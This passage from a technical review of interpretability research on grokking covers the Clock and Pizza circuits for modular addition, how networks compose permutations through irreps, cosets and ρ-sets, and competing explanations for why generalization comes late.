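The two numbers in parentheses then determine the activity of the whole group. They are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the group's activity depends on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which a and b are still separate. The disc is a projection of the torus onto two dimensions.

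The Clock's cos(w(a+b)) cannot appear in either case, because adding a wave in a to a wave in b does not create a product of the two. So the theorem excludes the Clock by assumption, and the argument depends on whether real neurons have the assumed form.

To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two models that Zhong and colleagues released as examples of a Pizza and a Clock. In each model, they computed the principal components of the neurons of one frequency, which are the directions in which the neurons' activity varies most. In both models, two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the activity along them formed a disc. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, four components each explained about 25 percent of the variance, as expected for a torus.

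They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, the peaks clustered near a = b, as expected if each neuron's phases for the two inputs are equal. The peak distributions for the two kinds of attention were at least five times closer to each other than either was to the side-by-side MLP's. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

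### How much of the distinction survives

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The results do show that ordinary attention often multiplies less than Zhong and colleagues supposed, and that a network's type of attention does not by itself reveal its algorithm. But the two released models behave differently despite their similar discs. A network that relied on the disc alone should have trouble when a and b are nearly opposite, as Model A did. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b, even when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle.

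The difference may lie in the small remainder that the disc leaves unexplained, since a component can strongly affect the output while accounting for little of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. The replacement experiments of McCracken and colleagues show that such networks can still give the right answers without this extra term, but not that the logits keep their pattern.

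Gradient symmetricity also still separates the two designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the distance between the two designs' scores at 0.77, compared with 1.24 between networks with ordinary attention and the side-by-side MLPs. They stress that individual networks overlap, and they are right that neither measure sorts every network correctly. But the distributions have different centers despite overlapping, which suggests a difference of degree.

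Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have refuted the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, with attention doing the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues divided the work between the attention heads and the MLP, and most of their evidence concerns the MLP's output, so a disc at the MLP's input does not count against it. The logits of their main network fit the Clock better than the Pizza. A sum of Clock cosines explained 95 percent of the variance, but could have explained at most 8/π², or about 81 percent, if the logits had followed the Pizza formula exactly. Nanda and colleagues also used much stronger weight decay than Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, whose results may not carry over to networks trained that way.

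Multiplication before the MLP's nonlinearity does seem to occur in at least one other kind of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise. Its input was pictures of two letters standing for numbers a and b modulo 23, and it had to generate a picture of the letter for their sum. The network grokked the task, and its attention weights and values both contained waves at the same four frequencies. In the input to the MLP's nonlinearity, waves in a or b alone had largely disappeared, and products such as cos(wa) sin(wb) dominated.

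The Clock and the Pizza are therefore best treated as two ends of a range. All of these networks place numbers on circles, combine them and add up contributions from several frequencies, so at that level they share one algorithm. They differ in how much multiplication their attention layers perform. The closer a network is to the Pizza end, the more its confidence depends on the distance between the two inputs. A network's place in this range can change during training. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a Clock and then fade.

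### Why training finds waves

One explanation for why networks represent numbers with waves is based on the margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others. McCracken and colleagues summarize a proof by Morwani and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their summed input. In these networks, the margin for a given size of weights is largest when each neuron carries a single frequency and every frequency is represented. The proof uses an unusual measure of weight size.

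He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, connect this to ordinary training. They show that while the weights are still small, lowering the usual loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin, meaning the right answer's logit minus the mean of all the logits. For a neuron that squares its input, one can work out its contribution to that margin. Let its input weights contain a wave of height α and phase φ at each frequency, and its output weights a wave of height β and phase ψ. The contribution is proportional to

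the sum over frequencies of α²β cos(2φ − ψ)

Different frequencies never mix in this sum, which is why waves are the natural units for the task. The cosine is largest when the output phase is twice the input phase, the relation that Yip and colleagues found in their network. Each term multiplies three heights together, so a neuron contributes most when it puts all its weight into a single frequency. If it divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, it contributes only 71 percent as much.

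Training follows the same formula. He and colleagues derive that, early on, each frequency in a neuron grows independently:

rate of change of α = 2p αβ cos(2φ − ψ)

rate of change of β = p α² cos(2φ − ψ)

A neuron starts with a random mixture of waves of all frequencies. Larger waves and those with better-aligned phases grow faster, while the phases rotate toward alignment, so a small early advantage soon becomes decisive. Because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency comes to dominate, He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They prove that when all frequencies start at the same size, the best-aligned one dominates with high probability. The proof assumes neurons that square their input, very small starting weights and training on the complete addition table.

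In a network with 512 ReLU neurons that adds modulo 23, every neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase was double its input phase. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with phases spread uniformly around the circle. This diversity cancels much of the noise that individual neurons produce. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value or the square after training kept accuracy at 100 percent, but replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4 percent, which is chance. The uniform spread of phases cancels the odd part of the activation function, so only the even part contributes to the answer.

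The distance factor remains in this network. For squaring neurons it is cos²(w(a−b)/2), and

cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

When summed over all frequencies, each cosine on the right becomes a spike at a single answer. The tallest spike is at a + b, and the spikes at 2a and 2b are half as high. For 3 + 5, the tallest is at 8, with smaller ones at 6 and 10. If the weights are large enough, the gap between the spikes is wide enough to clearly separate the correct answer from the others.

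He and colleagues also trained the network on three quarters of the table with strong weight decay, and it grokked. By the end of memorization, the frequencies it would eventually keep were already visible among noise from the others. Test accuracy had reached about 70 percent, but only because the network treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike and had often seen the swapped pair in training. Weight decay then removed the extra frequencies. The weights as a whole kept growing during the main drop in test loss, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' run they were already shrinking by that stage.

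The lottery explains why each neuron specializes, but not why networks with trainable embeddings use so few frequencies. Maximum-margin theory favors using all the frequencies, and networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding do so. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful, but they write that they do not know why.

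## Networks that multiply permutations and residues

Modular addition is unusually simple because a + b always equals b + a. The order usually matters when composing permutations, so this task is a harder test of whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. Three teams trained small networks of nearly the same design to compose permutations of five objects. The networks grokked, but the teams gave three different explanations of how they work.

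### Permutations, cosets and irreps

The group S₅ has 120 elements, but S₃, the group of six permutations of three objects, has the same kinds of structure. The product xy means applying y first and then x. If y swaps 2 and 3 and x swaps 1 and 2, then xy sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The product yx instead sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1.

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. The permutations in S₃ that leave 3 in place form a subgroup H with two elements, the identity and the swap of 1 and 2. Multiplying both by a fixed element x of S₃ gives a coset. The left coset xH contains the two permutations that send 3 to the same place as x does, and the right coset Hx contains the two that send the same object to 3 as x does.

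A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). It is irreducible, or an irrep, if it does not break down into smaller representations. One irrep of S₃ comes from an equilateral triangle with corners labelled 1, 2 and 3. Each permutation corresponds to the rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way, and each of these is a 2 × 2 matrix. The other two irreps of S₃ use single numbers. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign irrep assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, which take an odd number of swaps to produce.

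S₅ has seven irreps. Its "standard" irrep is the four-dimensional version of the triangle, with five evenly spaced vectors instead of three corners. For modular addition, the relevant irreps are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a generalization of the Clock. Their main network had no attention, just one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, with separate embeddings for the left and right permutations. They trained it on 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs in S₅ and proposed that it works as follows:

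1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights score each answer c by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

   tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, and abc⁻¹ is the identity when c = ab. For the triangle irrep, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for the three swaps and −1 for the two rotations, so the right answer scores 2 and every wrong one scores 0 or −1. For the rotations used in modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case of this method.

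Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The traces of the sign and standard irreps together explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the loss by 70 percent. Each embedding matrix could have used 120 independent directions but used 17, one for the sign irrep and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons carried the sign irrep, 119 carried the standard irrep, and two were always off.

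The ablations are also consistent with the proposal. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that varies with ρ(ab) for the standard irrep, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 for a uniform guess among 120 answers. Removing the parts that depend on a alone or b alone made no difference.

The evidence is weakest for the multiplication step. The ρ(ab) part accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variance of the standard neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU forms the product for one-dimensional irreps only. The entries of ρ(ab) can be read from the neurons, but this does not show that the network computed them by multiplying 4 × 4 matrices.

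### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this setup and trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. Each neuron adds one number that depends on the left permutation to another that depends on the right one, then applies ReLU. The researchers plotted these numbers and found that most neurons had only a few distinct values. Permutations with the same value formed a coset of some subgroup. S₅ has 156 subgroups, so the researchers could check every neuron against all of them.

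The simplest case is a neuron that computes

ReLU[sgn(x) − sgn(y)]

where sgn is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. If x is even and y is odd, the neuron's value is 2. If x and y have the same sign, the two terms cancel. If x is odd and y is even, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. An active neuron therefore guarantees that xy is odd, but an inactive one leaves the question open. The network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect the remaining odd products.

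Other neurons use pairs of related subgroups. Let H₁ be the permutations that leave 1 in place and H₅ those that leave 5 in place. A neuron for this pair detects whether xy might send 5 to 1. Its values in the example of Stander and colleagues depend on an intermediate object k:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left value, if x sends k to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
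| Right value, if y sends 5 to k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose y sends 5 to 4 and x sends 4 to 1. Then xy sends 5 to 1, and the values 2 and −2 cancel. If x instead sends 2 to 1, xy cannot send 5 to 1, and the sum is 4, so the neuron is active. Of the 25 combinations, five cancel, ten are positive and ten are negative, so this neuron also needs a partner with reversed signs.

When the neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1, relative to the rest. A network with such neurons for all 25 pairs of objects can rule out every wrong answer, because a wrong permutation sends at least one object to the wrong place.

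Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering the trained networks. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they reversed the sign of both inputs to the neurons, which should preserve the cancellations, and fell to zero when they reversed only one, which should destroy them. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lets one neuron compute what otherwise takes a pair, and the loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Adding noise with a mean of 1, which pushes inactive neurons above zero, reduced accuracy to 88 percent, while noise with a mean of −1 reduced it only to 98 percent.

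They concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except in the trivial sense of multiplying signs. In their view, the logits resemble traces because the network counts how many cosets contain both ab and c. For the standard irrep, this count and the trace differ only by a constant, because tr ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The logits alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the network counts cosets or takes the trace of a matrix product.

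The interventions also provide only weak evidence for the coset account, although they could have refuted it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so the networks could use at most approximate cosets. Every intervention still changed the results in the same direction as on S₅.

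### Vectors that an irrep permutes

Wu and colleagues then looked more closely at which combinations of an irrep's entries each neuron uses. They found that the neurons are built from what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. For example, the three corners of the triangle form a ρ-set because every rotation or reflection in the irrep moves each corner to a corner.

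Each neuron has a pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, and all the neurons in one circuit share another vector a. For inputs x and y and a possible answer z, up to scaling,

left value = b · ρ(x)a

right value = −a · ρ(y)b′

output weight for z = −b · ρ(z)b′

The H₁–H₅ neuron fits this pattern exactly. Here b stands for object 1, b′ stands for object 5, and a has the components 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The matrix ρ(x) rearranges these components as x rearranges the objects, and b selects the one that lands on 1. The left value therefore depends only on the coset of x and is a combination of entries from a single irrep. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form. Each of the earlier teams had correctly described a property of individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together.

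A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair b, b′. Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only shuffle the set, and the sum covers the whole set, one can relabel the vectors and move x and y out of the ReLU:

score(z) = −(sum over b and b′ of) b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity and leaves every b′ unchanged. The ReLU is zero whenever b = b′, so the sum contains only products of different vectors, which are small. For a wrong answer, the matrix can move b′ onto b. The product is then as large as possible, and because it has a minus sign, it lowers that answer's score.

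In the triangle example, two different corners of length 1 have a dot product of −1/2, and each corner has a dot product of 1 with itself. If the dot products of a with the three corners are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. The traces, which are 2, 0 and −1, explain 80 percent of the variance in these scores. A similar mismatch between traces and scores may account for some of the 15 percent of logit variance that traces did not explain on S₅.

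The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, but in the Pizza algorithm, the margin varies with the distance between the inputs. Keeping the margin constant requires n² neurons for a set of n vectors. The standard irrep of S₅ has a set of five vectors, so it needs 25 neurons. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign irrep gives another four-dimensional irrep, but its smallest set has ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons.

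That difference helps explain a puzzle in the work of Chughtai and colleagues, who trained 50 networks on S₅ from different random starting weights. The networks learned different sets of irreps. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of algorithms, but which members of the family each one learns is somewhat arbitrary. The standard irrep appeared much more often than its sign-multiplied counterpart, although both have four dimensions. Wu and colleagues point out that networks learn an irrep more often when its smallest ρ-set is smaller. In the extreme case, none of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep. Its smallest set has 20 vectors, so a complete circuit would need 400 neurons, and each network had 128.

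*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of modular addition to any finite group and proves a theorem that explains part of the neurons' structure. The theorem applies to neurons that square their input, trained on the complete multiplication table with small logits. With probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single irrep and its complex conjugate. Its coefficient matrices shrink to rank one (each is a column vector times a row vector), and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relations in trained ReLU networks. The theorem does not predict that the vectors fall into a finite ρ-set.

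Networks are also not always more likely to learn irreps with small sets or few dimensions. In simulations on S₄, He and colleagues found that networks learned higher-dimensional irreps more often, because random starting weights give these irreps a larger initial share. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), networks tended to learn irreps together when the irreps had similar strength in the input encoding, and one after another when their strengths were far apart.

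### Turning an explanation into a proof

Several accounts had seemed to fit the same networks, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach, even if the explanation is wrong. A record of the program's steps is a mathematical proof, which is compact if the program takes less time than running the network on every input.

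The program for ρ-sets works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads in the idealized network. The lead is the same for every input pair, so a single run is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones in favor of a wrong answer.
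4. It counts a pair as correct if the lead exceeds this limit.

Suppose the idealized network's lead is 10. If the differences between the real and idealized logits can reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must answer that pair correctly. If the limit is 12, the program cannot count the pair as correct, even if the network answers it correctly. A vague or mistaken explanation produces a poor idealized network, which makes the limits too large to guarantee anything.

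Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Running all 14,400 pairs through a network took 2.20 seconds on average, while the ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. The earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee. A similar program based on cosets returned an accuracy bound of zero for every network, and the trace account doesn't explain what the ReLU does.

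The other 55 percent were also accurate, since average accuracy over all 100 networks was 100 percent, but most of them depart from the explanation. Of the 100 networks, 45 either did not use the same vector a throughout a circuit or lacked neurons for some of the pairs b, b′. The average guarantee was 91.7 percent for the 55 networks without these defects and 50.4 percent for all 100, so the 45 defective ones had an average guarantee of almost zero. For about ten networks, then, the explanation appeared to hold, but the guarantee still fell short of 95 percent.

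The networks with varying *a* had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Where pairs were missing, Wu and colleagues suspect that the neurons approximate an integral, as Yip and colleagues found for modular addition. Missing pairs were more common in other groups. For A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78 percent of the networks did not fit the explanation.

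A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation. A low one is only weak evidence against it, because the program that computes the guarantee may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves open, as Wu and colleagues concede their coset program may have done. The threefold speedup also does not include the time spent finding the ρ-sets. They ran that search several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. The proofs hold however the explanation was found, but with the search included, the total work was not less than brute force.

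### Multiplication by discrete logarithms

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is equivalent to adding modulo p − 1, as Power and colleagues had noted, so the numbers should form waves when arranged in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that earlier studies had found that networks trained on this multiplication use all frequencies, which had suggested a more complicated algorithm than the one for addition.

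For p = 7, that order comes from the powers of 3, with 7 subtracted as often as necessary:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 3 by 5 modulo 7, one adds their logarithms, 1 and 5, modulo 6 to get 0. The number with logarithm 0 is 1, which is also the remainder when 15 is divided by 7.

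Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113, with the same settings that Nanda and colleagues used for addition. The transformer memorized the training pairs by about epoch 500 and generalized between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then took the Fourier transform of the embedding twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once with them ordered by their discrete logarithms to base 3.

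| | Usual order | Logarithmic order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration of the spectrum (0 = evenly spread, 1 = one frequency) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85 percent of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1, so it separates even logarithms from odd ones, much as the sign irrep separates even permutations from odd ones. Frequencies 2 and 8 also give some numbers identical values because they share factors with 112. Only frequency 47 gives each of the 112 numbers its own point on the circle.

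In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found sparse spectra of this kind for ten primes from 59 to 113, and for about 80 percent of the random starting weights tried at 113. These results strongly support the reduction to addition, but they do not show how the network adds the logarithms. Nguyen assumes it uses the Clock's trigonometric identities, without fitting the Clock and Pizza formulas to the logits the way Zhong and colleagues did for addition. The networks in the other 20 percent of runs remain unexplained.

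The earlier finding of a dense spectrum was accurate for numbers in their usual order, but the researcher supplies that order, and the network's inputs are arbitrary symbols. Using another valid base for the logarithms would renumber the frequencies and leave the spectrum equally sparse. A dense spectrum is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks structure, unless the researcher has also computed the spectrum in bases that suit the task.

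A sparse spectrum can also mislead by making an incomplete analysis look finished. The irrep basis already gave a sparse description of the S₅ networks of Chughtai and colleagues, but Stander and colleagues saw the cosets only when they went back to the neurons' raw values for individual permutations. Group theory supplies a short list of bases to try in these tasks, whereas most of what a language model does has no known algebra that would supply such a list.

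## Why generalization comes late

Nanda and colleagues showed that a general circuit grows while test accuracy is still low. Their measurements do not explain why training builds this circuit when the network already fits its training data, or why that takes thousands of steps. The sizes of the weights and logits and the rank of the weight matrices all change around the jump in test accuracy, so researchers cannot tell from ordinary runs which of these changes matter. They have instead tested explanations by altering one feature of training at a time and measuring how the delay in generalization changes.

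### Circuit efficiency

Perfect training accuracy does not end training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, keeps falling as the right answer's logit moves further ahead, which favors larger weights. Weight decay favors smaller ones. Roughly speaking, training minimizes

cross-entropy + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where α is the strength of the decay and the weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights.

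Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that two circuits compete under this objective. One memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. A circuit is more efficient if it needs a smaller weight norm to produce logits of a given size. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 20 to put the logits of the right answers ten points ahead, and the general circuit needs a norm of 10. The penalty for memorizing is then four times as high. Training can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even though both already answer every training example correctly.

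If the general circuit were only more efficient, it would dominate from the start, so late generalization requires that it also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked in a simulation that these two conditions are enough to produce the delay. They replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, both correct on the training inputs. On the test inputs, one table was also correct, while the other gave wrong answers with high confidence. Training adjusted only how much each table contributed to the logits. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened equally fast, there was no delay.

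The theory also predicts that the amount of training data determines which circuit needs less weight. A memorizing circuit needs extra weight for nearly every added example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. Memorizing should therefore take less weight than generalizing on very small training sets and more on large ones. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. It depends only on the relative weight the two circuits need, so changing the strength of weight decay should not move it.

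They tested this on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers to isolate memorization. They trained others on large training sets to isolate the general circuit, and checked that waves of the expected form made up over 95 percent of the norm of these networks' logits. For logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the training set grew, but the general networks did not.

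The theory also implies that grokking can run backward. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried, and they reproduced the effect on many other tasks. Networks often lose an ability when they train on new material, but these networks saw no new examples, and the general circuit still answered all the remaining ones correctly. It is hard to explain why training would abandon that circuit unless something like a difference in efficiency favored memorization.

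Near the critical size, the theory allows a network to end up with a mixture of the two circuits, in which case test accuracy would rise late and only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues looked for this semi-grokking in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, about 12 to 16 percent of the table. At least six runs showed it clearly, including one that reached 83 percent test accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory would also have been consistent with one circuit dominating completely. They also suspect that many of the partial cases would have generalized fully with more training.

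Circuit efficiency explains why the network switches circuits, but not why it learns the general one more slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question. They also acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits.

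### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the slowness that does not involve weight decay. If the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In the lazy regime, the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training only chooses how to weight them. In the rich regime, the network's weights move far enough from their initial values θ₀ to change the features. According to Kumar and colleagues, a network groks when it first fits the training data with its initial features and only later learns features that suit the task.

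"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" gives three conditions for delayed generalization. The network must start in the lazy regime, and its initial features must match the task poorly. The training set must also be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

On this account, the delay should depend on the network's initial scale. A network with large outputs can fit its labels with tiny weight changes and so remain lazy. Shrinking its outputs or initial weights forces the weights to move further relative to their size. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay this way in various settings. Varma and colleagues accept that large initial weights can slow the development of the general circuit, but they expect a different cause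 in algorithmic tasks such as modular addition.

A model by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, is simple enough to solve. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1, one useful feature εy, and many features z that are pure noise. The network computes

f = uv × εy + w · z

and learns the numbers u and v and the list of weights w. If ε is small, the noise weights w quickly fit most of the training labels by chance correlations. The useful part, θ = εuv, grows slowly because the gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u. When both are small, neither grows much. Varma and colleagues made their general lookup table slow in the same way, by using a product of two numbers as its strength.

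With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the model grokked without weight decay. Decay can even prevent grokking, because θ settles at

1 − λ/(εq), or at zero if this is negative

where λ is the strength of the decay and q is the share of the labels' variance that the noise features cannot fit, here about 0.1. A decay of 0.001 therefore brings θ to zero, and the model never generalizes. When the useful feature was ten times stronger, the model grokked at every decay strength shown. Fast fitting followed by slow feature growth resembles the lazy-to-rich transition, although Gning and Dohmatob do not claim that the two are identical.

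The lazy-to-rich account can include weight decay when it is present. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one, and interprets weight decay as triggering or speeding up the slow phase.

### When rounding stops the training

Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, propose another reason why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. The logits keep growing after the network has fitted its training data, until the computer can no longer calculate the loss accurately. For logits z and right answer y, the loss is

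−z_y + max(z) + log Σ exp(z_k − max(z))

If the right answer's score is 17 points above every other answer's, it contributes 1 to the sum, and each wrong answer contributes about 0.00000004. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero and learning can stall. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes absorption, in which small terms disappear from a sum as they do here, from underflow, in which an exponential is itself too small for the computer to represent.

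If rounding is the obstacle, more accurate arithmetic should allow grokking without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues tried higher precision and, separately, replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Both MLPs and transformers then generalized on the common grokking tasks, and the modified softmax produced grokking without any regularization. A falling weight norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. On this account, weight decay helps because it keeps the logits small enough for training to continue. This explains why some networks never generalize, but it explains little about why others take so long to generalize, and it does not explain ungrokking.

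Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested whether growth in the size of a network's activations also contributes to the delay. He rescaled every vector in a transformer's residual stream to length 1 and limited each logit to between −10 and 10. On addition modulo 113, standard networks with a common normalization step generalized after 54,160 epochs on average. The networks with both limits took 2,480 epochs without weight decay and 2,400 with it, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Normalizing only the output matrix still left a long delay.

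The same constraint sped up generalization on modular multiplication, but on S₅ it prevented generalization within 100,000 epochs in all ten runs, while standard networks generalized in eight of ten. Yildirim suggests that vectors of fixed length suit the circles of modular arithmetic better than the structures needed for permutations. That explanation is uncertain, because the matrices of an irrep can also be written with a fixed overall size. The failure on S₅ shows that limiting size does not always shorten the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise concludes that the causal role of the weight norm remains unclear, despite its widely observed correlation with grokking.

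### Structure before the jump, low rank after it

Swaroop's results suggest that more than a trace of the algorithm is already in the network when the delay begins, so the network may not have to find it during the delay. Swaroop took networks trained on correct labels, saved as soon as they had memorized the training data, and rebuilt them from ideal waves. The saved networks got essentially none of the unseen pairs right, but the rebuilt versions got 85 percent right.

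When Swaroop kept the networks' learned wave heights and constant offsets instead of standardizing them, accuracy after rebuilding was only 37 to 63 percent at this early stage, depending on how many training labels were wrong. So the early networks have many of the right frequencies and phases, but their strengths are poorly balanced. The rebuilding also failed for networks with tanh activations, even after they had generalized, so it does not detect every version of the algorithm.

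Other researchers had proposed that networks grok because training pushes them toward simpler, low-rank weight matrices. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this on one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 97. They measured effective rank, which is k for a matrix that stretches k directions equally and maps the rest to zero, and takes intermediate values when the stretching is uneven. All 29 networks that grokked memorized their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95 percent test accuracy.

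The effective rank of the MLP's input matrix began to fall about 1,900 steps before the network reached 95 percent test accuracy, but in 28 of the 29 networks test accuracy had already passed 10 percent when the fall began. The rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the network reached 95 percent, whether it generalized early or late. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60 percent in networks that grokked and by 15 to 23 percent in those that only memorized.

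To test cause and effect, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank from the start by writing a matrix as a product of two thinner ones. Splitting a matrix in this way changes training even without a limit on rank, so they compared the limited networks with split matrices of full rank. There were five runs for each setting:

| Highest possible rank | Grokked, MLP input matrix limited | Average step at 95 percent | Grokked, embedding limited |
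| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 (no added limit) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 |

The averages include only runs that grokked, so the 12,500 steps in the last row come from a single run. A network that has grokked needs only about 13 directions of its MLP input matrix and eight of its embedding, so most of these rank limits were high enough for the solution. They still delayed or prevented grokking, or made no difference. In a simpler network, splitting the first matrix without limiting its rank made grokking seven to eight times faster. This full-rank comparison was needed to avoid attributing the speedup to low rank.

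Low rank therefore accompanies grokking in these networks but does not cause it. This does not refute the circuit efficiency explanation, which concerns the size of the weights rather than their rank. The fall in rank also overlaps with the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes the memorizing weights. Limiting rank from the start of training does not test the effect of that removal.

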